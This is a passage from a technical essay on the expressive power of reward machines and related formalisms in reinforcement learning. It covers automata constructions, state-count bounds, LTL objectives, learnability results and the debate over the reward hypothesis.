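The machine adds no randomness, since the environment transition determines the symbol and the symbol determines the next machine state. The reward for the step is ρ(u, L(s, a, s′)), which depends only on the current pair, the action and the next environment state. The pairs are therefore the states of an ordinary MDP, and any method that finds optimal policies for MDPs works on it. Three rooms and three machine states make nine pairs, but only four can occur on the errand: the hall without coffee, the kitchen with coffee, the hall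 with coffee, and the office at the end.

A defender of Markov rewards can accept all of this, since the product state records what Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom requires. Reward machines therefore count against the claim that a Markov reward on the given states is enough, but not against the claim that one exists on some larger set of states. They provide a systematic way to build that larger set.

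The policy usually needs the machine state too. If the robot receives the machine's rewards but chooses its moves from the room alone, it earns 0 unless it randomises, and randomising helps only a little. If it goes from the hall to the kitchen with probability q and always comes straight back, its expected return is

0.81q(1 − q)/(1 − 0.81q).

This is highest, at 0.39, when q is about 0.70. The robot can earn more than twice as much if it knows whether it has coffee.

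Sometimes a task needs a reward with memory even though its good policies depend only on the current state. In XOR, Alice wants a different action in each state. Suppose a reward machine records the latest action and gives a reward of 1 whenever the next action differs. With γ = 0.9, both good policies have a return of 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9, and both bad ones have a return of 0. The machine therefore realises the task in the equal sense, which no Markov reward on the two original states can do.

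The reverse can happen if the agent does not see the whole environment state. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested agents on an invisible path through a grid. Leaving the path sent the agent back to the start, and reaching the end earned a reward of 1. A machine for this reward needs only one state before the end, because it only has to detect success. But the agent has to remember which steps were on the path. Agents without memory succeeded 6% of the time, and adding a particular exploration bonus reduced this to 0%. The same bonus raised the success rate of the best agents with memory from 17% to 63%.

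Malegaonkar and colleagues adopt a stricter standard for such cases. They call a machine "perfect" if its state, together with the current observation and action, predicts the next observation and reward as accurately as the entire history does. A machine can compute the right rewards without meeting this standard. Such a machine gives the agent enough memory to act well only if the agent can observe the rest of the state.

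### Exactly which rewards fit

Let Σ be a set of event symbols and, for each non-empty string w over Σ, let R(w) be the reward the agent should get at the last step of w. For simplicity, we treat the end of an episode as a machine state that outputs reward 0 from then on. A reward machine can produce R if and only if R takes finitely many values and, for each value v, the strings with R(w) = v form a regular language.

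One direction of the proof starts with a machine that outputs R. The machine has finitely many states and symbols, so it can output only finitely many different rewards. For any value v, we can build an automaton that makes the same transitions as the machine and also stores the last reward output. This automaton still has finitely many states. If it accepts a string exactly when the stored reward is v, it recognises exactly the strings to which R assigns v, so those strings form a regular language.

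In the other direction, suppose R takes the values v₁ to v_k, and the strings that receive each value form a regular language. Then for each value, there is a finite automaton that recognises its strings. We can build a machine that runs all k automata in parallel and whose state is the list of their current states. Each new symbol updates every automaton. Since each string receives exactly one reward, exactly one automaton is then in an accepting state, and the machine outputs the value for that automaton. There are finitely many possible lists, so this is a reward machine, and it outputs the rewards given by R.

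In the coffee errand, a string earns 1 if it ends at its first office event and coffee comes at least once before that event. Every other string earns 0. Both sets of strings are regular.

Toro Icarte and colleagues stated this boundary in terms of regular expressions, a notation for regular languages. In 2018 they applied it to strings of events, and in the longer paper to strings of environment transitions. The two versions agree if every transition has its own symbol, which is possible in any finite environment. A machine with a single state can then express every Markov reward. If transitions share symbols, a simple machine must give the same reward to all histories with the same event string, so the choice of labels limits what it can reward.

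The theorem rules out rewards that depend on an unbounded count, and tasks about infinite runs need separate treatment. But if every episode ends within N steps, the theorem rules out nothing, because there are finitely many event strings and every finite set of strings is regular. Whether a reward machine is practical for a task often depends more on how many states it needs than on whether one exists. With two symbols and episodes of up to 20 steps, for example, a machine that records the whole history needs 1,048,575 states before the end.

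### Counting the states

The Myhill–Nerode theorem gives the smallest number of states a finite automaton needs, and the argument carries over to reward machines. Two histories are distinguishable if some sequence of further events would earn a different reward at its last step depending on which history came before it. The smallest reward machine has one state for each group of indistinguishable histories.

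A reward machine needs at least one state for each group of indistinguishable histories. If two histories lead to the same state, the machine gives the same rewards for the same events from then on, so the histories are indistinguishable. One state per group is also enough. From the group containing history h, the symbol σ leads to the group containing h followed by σ, and the machine gives the reward R(hσ). Any history in the group gives the same result, because they all lead to the same future rewards. If there are infinitely many groups, no reward machine can produce R.

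The coffee errand has three groups:

- No coffee yet and no office yet. Going to the office next would earn 0, but coffee and then the office would earn 1.
- Coffee but no office yet. Going to the office next would earn 1.
- The episode has ended. Nothing would earn anything.

For any two of these, some sequence of events would lead to different rewards, so the machine needs exactly three states. A designer who leaves out the end state because no further events can occur there needs only two.

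If the robot has to bring both coffee and mail to the office, in either order, histories fall into four groups before the end: nothing collected, coffee only, mail only, and both, whichever came first. In general, collecting n items in any order takes 2ⁿ states before the end. No fewer will do, because if one history includes an item that another lacks, collecting all the other items and then going to the office earns the reward after the first history but not after the second. If the robot must collect the items in a fixed order, and out-of-order visits don't count, n + 1 states are enough. Ten items need 1,024 states in any order, but only 11 in a fixed order.

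Letting the robot choose the order requires a much larger machine than fixing the order, but a fixed order may force the robot to take a longer route. The product state space grows in proportion to the machine, because each machine state comes with its own copy of the environment.

### From a formula to a machine

A machine with 1,024 states is too large to draw by hand, and even small machines can be awkward to write. Camacho and colleagues therefore treat reward machines as a common format into which a program can translate more convenient languages, such as LTLf, the version of linear temporal logic for finite sequences.

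Write F for "eventually", meaning now or at some later step, and c and o for the coffee and office events. The errand is then

F(c ∧ F o),

which means that at some point there is coffee, and from that point on there is eventually an office visit. One way to turn the formula into an automaton is to track what must still happen for it to be true:

1. At the start, F(c ∧ F o) must still happen. Any event other than c leaves this unchanged.
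2. After c, only F o must still happen. Any event other than o leaves this unchanged.
3. After o, nothing more must happen. The formula is true, and stays true whatever comes next.

These three situations are the states of the automaton, and only the last is accepting. After the first c, the remaining requirement is F o. In full, it is "F o, or F(c ∧ F o)", since the robot could fetch coffee again, but the second option already includes an office visit and so implies F o.

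Giving a reward of 1 on every move that ends in the accepting state produces a reward machine. If entering the office ends the episode, this machine gives the same rewards as the hand-drawn one. If it doesn't, the robot keeps receiving 1 at every step after its delivery. Camacho and colleagues prevent this with an extra condition: after coffee, the robot must be in the office at the last step of the sequence and at no earlier one. The history so far meets this condition at the moment of delivery. One step later, the office visit is no longer the last step, so the formula is false and the rewards stop.

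A designer can also attach different rewards to several formulas. Camacho and colleagues run the automata for all the formulas side by side and, at each step, add up the rewards of those in an accepting state. If the automata have m₁, m₂, …, m_n states, the reward machine has at most m₁ × m₂ × … × m_n states. Two three-state automata, for example, give at most nine states and four possible outputs: zero, either reward alone, or the sum of both. Camacho and colleagues prove that this machine always gives exactly the reward the formulas specify.

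### What LTLf leaves out

Every LTLf formula describes a regular language, but LTLf cannot describe every regular language. Suppose a café robot earns a reward of 1 for every second coffee it delivers. A reward machine needs only two states for this, like the automaton that checks for an odd number of 1s. No LTLf formula can express "an even number of deliveries". Each formula has a fixed depth of nested operators, so on sequences in which every step is a delivery, it gives the same answer for n steps as for n + 1 once n is large enough. One of those answers must be wrong, because only one of the two numbers is even.

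Reward machines are therefore strictly more expressive than LTLf rewards. Camacho and colleagues list other languages that are as expressive as reward machines. Linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf) can describe every regular language, though its syntax is less intuitive. LTL-RE, which combines temporal logic with regular expressions, is just as expressive and has a more intuitive syntax. Plain regular expressions would also work. A designer can specify the reward in whichever language is easiest for the task and have it translated into a reward machine.

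Translating an LTLf formula can produce an automaton whose size is doubly exponential in the formula's length. For example, suppose a robot reads a series of door codes, each with n binary digits. Then a bell rings, and the robot reads one more code. It earns a reward if the last code matches an earlier one. A formula can express this by requiring that some earlier code match the last one, checking each of the n digits in turn. The formula's length grows roughly as n².

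The machine needs far more states than that. Before the bell rings, any code could still be the last, so the machine's state has to record the whole set of codes so far. There are 2ⁿ possible codes, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets. Histories with different sets are distinguishable, because a code in only one of the sets would earn the reward after one history but not the other. There are 256 possible sets with three digits and more than four billion with five.

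These are worst cases, and Camacho and colleagues report that existing translation tools work well in practice. They give the same doubly exponential bound for the backward-looking logic of Bacchus and colleagues. A tighter bound holds for that logic because whether a past formula is true now depends only on the current events and on which of its parts were true one step ago. A machine that records the truth of all k parts needs at most 2ᵏ states, plus one for the start. A designer who can state a task equally briefly in either direction therefore has good reason to use the backward-looking logic.

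### Noisy rewards

An ordinary reward machine gives the same reward whenever the same events occur in the same order. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, the 2025 long version of a 2022 conference paper, describes a task where this is unrealistic. An agent has to find equipment, mine gold or platinum, and take the ore to market while avoiding traps. The reward varies with the purity of the ore and the market price, so the same sequence of events might yield 0.95 one day and 1 the next.

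A stochastic reward machine has the same states and transitions as an ordinary one, but each output is a probability distribution instead of a number. The agent's reward is a random draw from that distribution. An ordinary reward machine is the special case in which every distribution puts all its probability on one number.

Random rewards do not let a reward machine express any more tasks, as long as only expected return matters. Two machines are equivalent in expectation if their outputs have the same means after every sequence of events. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* includes a proof that such machines have the same optimal policies. They also rank all policies identically, because a policy's value is an expected sum, which doesn't change when each reward is replaced with its mean. Any stochastic machine can therefore be replaced with an ordinary one that gives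 the same ranking.

Noisy rewards are a problem when the agent has to learn the reward machine from experience. If the same sequence of events has produced rewards of both 0.95 and 1, no ordinary reward machine fits the data. Even if no sequence has repeated, a learning method will tend to add states to explain differences that are only noise.

The proposed algorithm takes a known limit on the noise, ε, and accepts a machine as long as every observed reward is within ε of the mean the machine assigns it. When an episode violates this, the algorithm first tries to adjust the means while keeping the machine's structure. If that fails, it searches for the smallest machine that fits all the conflicting episodes so far, trying one state, then two, and so on. Finally, it re-estimates the means from the recorded rewards.

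With enough exploration, the algorithm converges in the limit to a machine that is equivalent in expectation to the true one, and the agent converges to an optimal policy. The proof assumes that any two reward distributions that both fit within a window as wide as the widest distribution have the same mean, so that noise never hides a real difference. For example, rewards could be spread evenly between 0 and 1 in one case and between 0.1 and 0.9 in another, since both have a mean of 0.5. The assumption fails if the second range is instead 0.1 to 0.2, because a draw of 0.15 could come from either distribution and their means differ.

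The experiments ran this algorithm and two others ten times each. One was JIRP, an existing method for learning ordinary machines. The other replayed each conflicting episode many times and averaged the rewards before looking for a machine. In the mining task, the new algorithm reached an optimal policy sooner than the averaging method, while JIRP tried larger and larger machines until it ran out of time. The second task was a farming cycle of planting, watering, harvesting and selling, in which the same episode rarely occurs twice. There the averaging method stalled because it needed five samples of the same episode, JIRP again ran out of time, and the new algorithm learned the optimal policy. Without the noise, all three performed equally well in both tasks.

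## What reward machines still cannot express

Some tasks need more memory than any reward machine has. Others can't be expressed because the objective discounts rewards or takes an expectation over returns, and a larger machine doesn't change that.

### Counting without a limit

Suppose the delivery robot collects and delivers parcels in any order, then presses a button that ends the episode. It earns 1 if it has delivered exactly as many parcels as it collected, and 0 otherwise. It cannot deliver a parcel it doesn't have.

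Histories that leave different numbers of parcels undelivered are distinguishable. For example, two deliveries and a button press would earn 1 after a history that leaves two parcels undelivered, but 0 after one that leaves five. There are therefore infinitely many groups of histories, so no finite reward machine can produce this reward.

If the robot never carries more than n parcels, the machine only has to distinguish the numbers from 0 to n, so n + 1 non-terminal states are enough. Every real robot has such a limit. In practice, though, the machine grows with the limit, and the designer has to build a new one whenever the limit rises.

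*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to the machine. Each transition depends on the machine state, the event and whether each counter is zero. It can raise or lower a counter by a fixed whole number, but not below zero. The parcel task then needs one counter and one non-terminal state. The machine adds 1 for each collection, subtracts 1 for each delivery, and gives a reward of 1 if the counter is zero when the robot presses the button.

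A finite reward machine can count visits to a state up to a fixed limit, but it cannot keep an unlimited count. Bester and colleagues overstate this restriction when they say that finite machines cannot handle any problem that involves counting visits to a state.

With two counters, the automaton can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so in principle it can produce any reward that a program can compute from the history. But the simulation may need many internal moves between events, and no general method can determine whether it will ever finish. An agent that needs its reward before the next step can use only computations that finish by then.

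The first experiment used a grid with letters on some squares. The agent had to visit square A N times, after which A turned into B, then visit B and C once each, then visit square D N times. One counting automaton covered every N, while the reward machine methods needed a separate machine and policy for each. Over 40 trials, the counting automaton needed fewer interactions with the environment. In an office version, the robot collected a random amount of mail, made one coffee for each person with mail, and delivered everything. The counting automaton for this task needed two counters and three non-terminal states, however much mail there was, while the equivalent reward machine grew with the maximum amount of mail. On a third task, which a finite machine can express, the two approaches learned about equally fast.

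The agent still has to learn what to do at each counter value. Bester and colleagues limit the length of every episode, which also limits the counters. If episodes last at most 100 steps and each step adds at most 1 to each counter, two counters have up to 101² = 10,201 combinations for every pair of environment state and machine state. Because the counters are limited, a large enough ordinary reward machine could produce the same rewards. Counters let the designer write a shorter description that works for any episode limit, but they don't by themselves shrink the policy the agent has to learn.

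Bester and colleagues speed up learning by using each real step many times. The automaton can compute the reward the step would have earned at each of the other counter values, so the agent updates its estimates for all of them. This saves interactions with the environment but adds computation.

### Remembering a route

Suppose an agent has to find treasure in a maze and return by exactly the route it took. A single counter can record the length of the route but not the order of the turns. Varricchione and colleagues instead give the machine a stack, a pile of symbols that it can read and change only at the top. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way out. On the way back, it checks that each move is the opposite of the top symbol, then removes that symbol. If the agent went up, right and right, it must return left, left and down.

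Pushdown reward machines can express every task in a deterministic context-free language, which is a set of strings that a deterministic machine with one stack can recognise. Their expressive power is strictly between that of automata with one counter and automata with two.

A counting automaton can store the route as a number in base 4, with one digit per move. After 20 moves, this number can take more than a trillion values. Varricchione and colleagues prove that for some tasks a stack can handle, the number of configurations any counting automaton needs grows exponentially with episode length. But the number of possible stacks can grow exponentially too, so seeing the whole stack gives an agent no advantage.

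The saving comes from showing the agent only the top k symbols. In the maze, the top symbol alone determines the right move home, so the agent has to distinguish only five cases: four directions and an empty stack. Varricchione and colleagues state that the top k symbols are enough if all stacks that share them have the same optimal value and the same best actions. This condition is stricter than necessary. With discounting, a long way home is worth less than a short one, so the maze can fail the condition even though the top symbol always gives the right move.

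The maze experiments used 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 mazes. The agent that saw only the top symbol of the stack succeeded on all three. The agent that saw the whole stack succeeded only on the smallest, as did a counting automaton with ordinary Q-learning. A counting automaton that updated its estimates for every counter value never succeeded in the maze, but it did about as well as the top-symbol agent on a version of the letter task where one counter is enough. Part of the gap in the maze comes from computing time, because episodes had a time limit and the counting automaton had to perform exponentially many additions to encode the route.

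In another experiment, the agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then respond, in reverse order, to whether each number was odd or even. An agent with a pushdown machine learned this much better than agents without any machine, including one with a recurrent neural network, which has its own memory. However, a stack of at most eight odd-or-even symbols has only 511 possible contents, so a finite reward machine could have done the same job. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of explicit memory but not of a stack in particular. A delivery task gives better evidence for the stack. Agents that trained on sequences of four deliveries, with a separate policy for each subtask, eventually managed sequences of eight using the same machine.

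### Storing values

Both counting and pushdown machines need a finite list of events. If an event carries a number, such as "move north by 3", the designer has to define a separate event for each number. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) avoids this by using a language developed for checking the behaviour of running software. A specification in this language can store a value from one event and use it later, for example to require a move north by any distance and then a move south by the same distance.

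After each event, a monitor reduces the specification to what still has to happen and uses this remainder as the machine state. It also classifies the specification as true, false, true for now or false for now. The designer attaches rewards to these verdicts and can add rewards for progress through the specification.

In their main experiment, the letter A showed a number N from 1 to 10, and the agent then had to visit B, C and finally D N times. The monitor-based agent learned the task for every N. The counting automata failed above N = 3 only because they had been built for numbers up to 3, a limit Donnelly and colleagues call arbitrary. For N up to 3, the counting automaton that updated its estimates for every counter value learned fastest. A designer could have built the automata for numbers up to 10, so the result shows a difference in convenience.

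A second experiment fixed N at 1 and hid the monitor's state from one agent. That agent did not reliably learn the task, while the agents that could see the state succeeded, with or without rewards for progress.

Donnelly and colleagues also compare how long specifications have to be. In their example, the agent visits A some number of times and then B. It must visit C next if it visited A fewer than M times, and D otherwise. A counting automaton can check this with the same number of states for every M, although Donnelly and colleagues say it needs about M branches because it can only test whether a counter is zero. On the first visit to A, the automaton adds M − 1 to a counter, and each later visit subtracts 1 until the counter reaches zero. When the agent visits B, the counter is above zero exactly if there were fewer than M visits to A.

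Stored values can give the monitor infinitely many states, and then the usual guarantee that Q-learning converges no longer applies. The experiments used tasks with finitely many monitor states. Donnelly and colleagues leave open exactly which rewards their language can express.

### Tasks about infinite runs

"Eventually reach the goal", "never enter the lab" and "keep returning to the office forever" can be written as LTL formulas over infinite sequences. Tracking any of them takes very little memory, but discounted rewards cannot rank policies by the probability that the formula is true.

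Suppose a robot moves to the goal with probability ε at each step and otherwise waits. Arrival pays 1 and ends the episode. The value V of this policy satisfies V = ε + γ(1 − ε)V, so

V = ε/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

The table gives the values for γ = 0.99.

| Chance of moving at each step | Discounted value | Probability of eventually arriving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

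As ε approaches 0, the discounted value approaches 0. The probability of arriving is 1 for every positive ε but 0 when ε = 0.

No other choice of rewards would reproduce this jump, because a reward machine's value changes continuously with the policy. If rewards are at most 1 and γ is 0.99, everything after the first 1,000 steps adds less than 0.005 to the value, and a small enough change in the policy makes little difference to the first 1,000 steps. The same reasoning works for any precision and any constant discount below 1. To rank policies by their probability of arriving, a reward machine would have to give every positive ε the same value. By continuity, ε = 0 would then have that value too, although it should rank lower.

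Discounting can also make the wrong policy optimal. Suppose a shortcut reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise traps the robot forever, while a safe route has a 0.0001 chance of reaching the goal at each step and can be tried indefinitely. The safe route is certain to succeed eventually, but with γ = 0.99 its value is only about 0.01, while the shortcut's is 0.9. γ would have to be about 0.99999 for the safe route to have the higher value, and a designer who doesn't know the probabilities can't tell how high to set it.

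Scalar rewards have this problem only when the discount is below 1. Bowling and colleagues' theorem also allows a discount of 1. If the designer uses a discount of 1 until the robot arrives, the expected sum of rewards equals the probability of arriving. This method does not work for "keep returning to the office forever", because no finite number of visits shows that the robot will keep returning.

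### Why these tasks are hard to learn

Even an agent that is given the LTL formula directly may be unable to learn the task with any guarantee. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses a standard criterion called PAC ("probably approximately correct"), which requires the learner to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability. The number of steps it needs is allowed to depend on the required accuracy and confidence and on the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

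They prove that an LTL formula meets this criterion if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which we can always tell whether it is true. "Stay upright for 100 steps" meets it, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the lab" do not.

The proof uses two environments that look the same until something rare happens. In the first, action a1 reaches the goal with probability p, and action a2 leads to a trap with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the second, the two actions are swapped. Until the agent sees one of these rare transitions, it can only guess which environment it is in, and a policy that is nearly optimal in one is bad in the other. To be right with probability at least 1 − δ in both, it needs at least

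log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

samples. With δ = 0.1, this is about 160 samples for p = 0.01 and about 16,000 for p = 0.0001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment.

Yang and colleagues extend this to every formula that can't be settled in a fixed number of steps. For any such formula, there is a sequence of events that gives one verdict if it repeats forever, but however late the agent leaves it, the opposite verdict can still follow. They build a similar pair of environments around that repeating sequence.

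Discounted reward avoids the difficulty because rare transitions hardly affect it. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.99 and p is 0.0001, choosing the wrong action forever lowers the expected discounted reward by only about 0.01. The agent can therefore be nearly optimal without knowing which environment it is in. Discounted reward is easier to learn because it varies continuously with the transition probabilities, but this continuity also prevents it from expressing the task.

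Yang and colleagues tested several published algorithms on the two environments. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the algorithms needed many more samples to have a 90% chance of finding a nearly optimal policy. LTL can still be useful in practice, because the theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible environment. A designer who knows a lower limit on the transition probabilities can still get such a guarantee. Other options are to set a deadline, accept whatever accuracy the learner reaches, or change the meaning of the temporal operators.

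### Rewarding the long-run average

Another approach is to keep the reward machine but maximise the average reward per step over an infinite run. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows how to do this for every ω-regular task. An ω-regular language is a set of infinite strings that a finite automaton can recognise by checking which of its states occur infinitely often. These languages include everything LTL can express.

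Some tasks still need memory when the objective is average reward. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. After that visit, a successful car stays away forever, so its average under a Markov reward is the reward for staying away. A car that never visits the station has the same average. A reward machine can distinguish the two cars with three states, which record no visit, one visit or more than one. It gives a reward of 1 per step after exactly one visit and 0 otherwise.

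The general construction must also avoid giving full reward to a robot that could satisfy its task but never does. Suppose the robot must keep returning to the office forever. If it received a reward of 1 per step whenever it was in a group of states where it could keep doing this, it could collect the full reward by pacing between the kitchen and the hall without ever entering the office. The construction therefore picks simple routes that satisfy the task, with one action for each state on the route. Only runs that eventually keep to one of these routes forever average a reward of 1 per step.

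The machine has to read the environment's states and actions to check the route. Earlier work showed that machines reading only event labels cannot do this for every task. The designer does not need to know the transition probabilities.

The translation guarantees that a policy with the highest average reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula, but it does not preserve the ranking of other policies. A robot that wanders at random keeps returning to the office forever with probability 1, so the formula ranks it equal to a robot on a fixed route. The reward machine gives the wandering robot a lower average reward because it never settles on a route.

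*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* also gives an algorithm that approaches an optimal policy by solving a sequence of discounted problems. The algorithm converges only in the limit, with no guarantee after any finite number of steps, which is consistent with Yang and colleagues' theorem.

Some tasks combine a requirement on the infinite run with a quantity to optimise, such as patrolling forever while using as little energy as possible. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) combines the two in one machine and gives an algorithm that learns nearly optimal policies without a model of the environment. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses machines that can also make random moves, choose between several moves, or move without reading an event.

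### Comparing 17 ways to state an objective

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms, or ways to state an objective. An objective ranks the policies in an environment. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. The paper settles whether this holds for every pair of formalisms, in both directions.

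Five of the formalisms are mutually incomparable, meaning that each can express an order that none of the other four can.

| Formalism | What determines a policy's rank | An order it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Expected discounted sum of the machine's rewards | Every positive chance of moving ties, above never moving |
| LTL | Probability that a formula is true | Three deterministic policies in strict order, in a deterministic environment |
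| Average reward | Long-run average of a Markov reward | One policy above another that differs only early in the run |
| Regularised reward | Expected discounted Markov reward, plus a term for the policy's action probabilities | The two good XOR policies above the two bad ones |
| Function of expected return | f(J), where J is the expected return under a Markov reward | An even mixture of actions in each of two states, above every other policy |

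LTL cannot strictly order three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment. Each policy produces a single trajectory, which either satisfies the formula or doesn't, so the probability of satisfying it has only two possible values, 0 and 1. Average reward cannot distinguish a good first step from a bad one, because a single step has no effect on an infinite average. LTL can do so with a formula about the first step, and discounted rewards can too.

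Reward machines cannot express the objective "reach the goal with probability at least 0.5", but a function of expected return can. Suppose a robot makes one choice and reaches the goal with probability p. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, the expected return J equals p, and f(J) can be 1 when J is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so all policies that meet the threshold tie. A reward machine, an LTL formula or an average reward in effect scores each trajectory and averages the scores. The average is a straight line in p, as in the choice between sweeping and delivering, so it cannot be flat above 0.5 and lower below it. More memory would change the scores, but their average would still be a straight line in p. Averaging is also the obstacle to expressing constraints on expected returns.

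Regularised reward often includes a bonus for random behaviour, which encourages exploration. When the agent chooses between two actions only once, the bonus can make an even mixture better than either action alone. Reward machines, LTL and average reward also cannot express this preference, because their objectives are linear in p, the probability of choosing the first action, and a linear function cannot peak at p = 1/2. If there are two such choices, in different states, no function f(J) of the expected return J can express it either. The agent can change the probabilities in one state and compensate in the other without changing J, so f(J) cannot rank the even mixture above every other policy.

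Regularised reward cannot express XOR. The bonus in each state depends only on the policy's action probabilities in that state, so the values of the two good policies still have the same sum as those of the two bad ones. A reward machine can express XOR by remembering the last action, and LTL can express it with a formula that is true when the first two actions differ. A function f of the expected return J can also express it. If a1 adds the same amount to J in either state and a2 adds nothing, both good policies have a J of that amount, while the bad ones have twice as much or none, so the designer can make f highest at that amount. Subramani and colleagues prove the remaining cases.

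Some of Subramani and colleagues' other results depend on unrealistically general definitions. They prove, for example, that a function f applied to the return of each trajectory can express any scoring of trajectories. Suppose an environment has eight transitions, with rewards from 1 to 8, and the discount is 0.1. A return of 3.152… then means that the agent made transitions 3, 1, 5 and 2, in that order. Because the return encodes the whole trajectory, f can assign any score to each trajectory. No one would design a reward this way, and a learner would struggle with it. Another result requires a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which is 18 rewards for three rooms and two actions. They acknowledge that such technicalities may limit the practical importance of their results.

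A more serious limitation for reward machines is that the comparison covers only stationary policies over environment states, which Subramani and colleagues chose because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce them. Designers usually let the agent see the machine state too, which more than doubled the robot's best return in the coffee errand, but the comparison excludes policies that use it. If the designer instead treats the product states as the environment's states, the policies can use the machine's memory, but the machine's reward is then an ordinary Markov reward.

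The comparison also does not cover how hard each objective is to optimise. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms is tractable in general. Only one of the 17 formalisms can express every policy order, and it requires the designer to write down the order directly.

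## Where the positions part on the reward hypothesis

The theorems about Markov rewards and reward machines are consistent with one another, but the researchers who proved them still disagree about the reward hypothesis. They differ on what counts as a task, who chooses the states, how many environments one reward has to work in, and whether a goal has to satisfy the axioms.

### One good policy or a ranking of every policy

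If a task is defined as a single deterministic stationary policy, a Markov reward can express every task. Skalse and Abate's construction gives a reward of 0 for each action that the policy prescribes and −1 for any other.

If a task is a strict ranking of every policy, most tasks have no Markov reward. Suppose an agent cycles through three states whatever it does and has two actions in each. Its eight deterministic policies can be strictly ranked in 40,320 ways. Each state contributes its own term to a policy's value, so a reward determines only which action is better in each state and by how much. There are 2³ = 8 ways to choose the better actions and 6 ways to order the states by how much the choice matters. The most important choice may or may not outweigh the other two combined, which doubles the total. Markov rewards can therefore produce 8 × 6 × 2 = 96 of the rankings, or one in 420.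 Nobody would want most of the others, though, so this count doesn't measure how often real tasks have no Markov reward.

If a task is defined as one policy, the reward hypothesis holds but is not very useful, because the designer has to know the right action in every state before writing the reward and could simply program the robot to take it. The Markov version of the hypothesis is false if a task is defined as a full ranking.

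Skalse and Abate choose rankings because training rarely reaches the optimal policy. Their construction for a single policy gives a reward of −1 for each step that differs from the prescribed policy. Suppose that policy takes the delivery robot to the office by a short route. Policy A goes the long way round, and its first three steps differ from the prescribed ones. Policy B takes the first step correctly and then drives down the stairs, which ends the run. With γ = 0.9, A has a return of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71 and B has a return of −0.9. The reward therefore ranks falling down the stairs above arriving late, and a learner that stops short of the optimum might end up with policy B.

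But the penalties do not all have to be 1. Any positive penalties leave the prescribed policy optimal, so the designer can set the penalty for the stairs to 10, which lowers B's return to −9. The argument from imperfect training is therefore a good reason to rank policies correctly when the difference between them is serious, but a weaker reason to demand the right order for every pair, including pairs that differ very little and policies that no learner would produce.

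A correct ranking doesn't guarantee good training either. Abel and Ho discuss reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to help a learner along. In their example, someone who wants to run a marathon in under four hours sets the intermediate goal of beating the previous day's time. If getting faster earns a reward and getting slower isn't penalized, the best plan is to alternate between the two forever. The standard solution gives each state a score Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, so that slipping back is penalized. Over an endless run, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the start state, so every policy's value changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. But the learner now gets feedback at every step instead of only at the finish, which can greatly affect what it ends up learning.

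Abel, Dabney and colleagues take an intermediate position in the appendix to their 2021 paper. Given a set of acceptable policies, Bob has solved the task once he finds one of them. Until then, Alice can measure his progress by how far his policy is from the nearest acceptable one. This distance ranks the bad policies, although the reward doesn't have to match that ranking. If distance means the number of states with a wrong action, the ranking also has the same weakness as equal penalties, because the policy that ends on the stairs has only one wrong action.

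This disagreement is partly a choice of definition and partly an empirical question. Skalse and Abate ask whether anyone can bound the worst loss from replacing several objectives with a single scalar reward. If that loss is small for the policies that training reaches, the rankings such a reward cannot express matter little in practice. One could also train the same learner many times with each of two rewards that share an optimal policy but rank other policies differently, then compare the resulting policies.

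### Who chooses the states

In the same appendix, Abel and colleagues consider the objection that all their negative results come from insisting on Markov rewards. They reply that Alice receives the environment with its states and actions already fixed. They say that allowing rewards to depend on history would also raise the question of whether the states must change. Eight years before Sutton named the reward hypothesis, Bacchus and colleagues had treated enlarging the states as an ordinary part of modelling a problem.

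Bowling and colleagues show how much depends on this. If Alice's preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a reward equal to the change in her utility u always expresses them:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history h followed by the transition t. Bowling and colleagues write that the reward hypothesis holds "trivially" on these terms.

The result is trivial in that the reward contains nothing that wasn't already in u. Suppose an agent alternates between two states and has two actions in each. Over runs of up to ten steps, there are 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 possible histories. The formula requires a utility for each, and Alice could get the same result by giving the whole reward u(h) at the end. A Markov reward on states and actions consists of four numbers, which together with a discount determine the value of all 2,046 histories. The claim that four numbers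 are enough is informative, and it is false for some goals.

Even with history-based rewards, the hypothesis still rules out every goal that violates one of the four axioms, such as a limit on an average. But it no longer rules out any particular pattern of preferences over individual histories.

But the formula doesn't help in practice if neither the agent nor the designer can remember the whole history. A reward machine avoids this problem when the task needs only a fixed amount of memory.

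XOR, in which Alice wants a different action in each of two alternating states, is such a task. A reward machine can give a reward of 1 whenever the action in s1 differs from the one just taken in s0. The two good policies then have a return of γ/(1 − γ²), or about 4.74 with γ = 0.9, and the two bad ones have a return of 0. An agent that flips a fair coin in each state has an expected return of 2.37, so it also ranks below both good policies, whereas it passed Miura's pair of thresholds.

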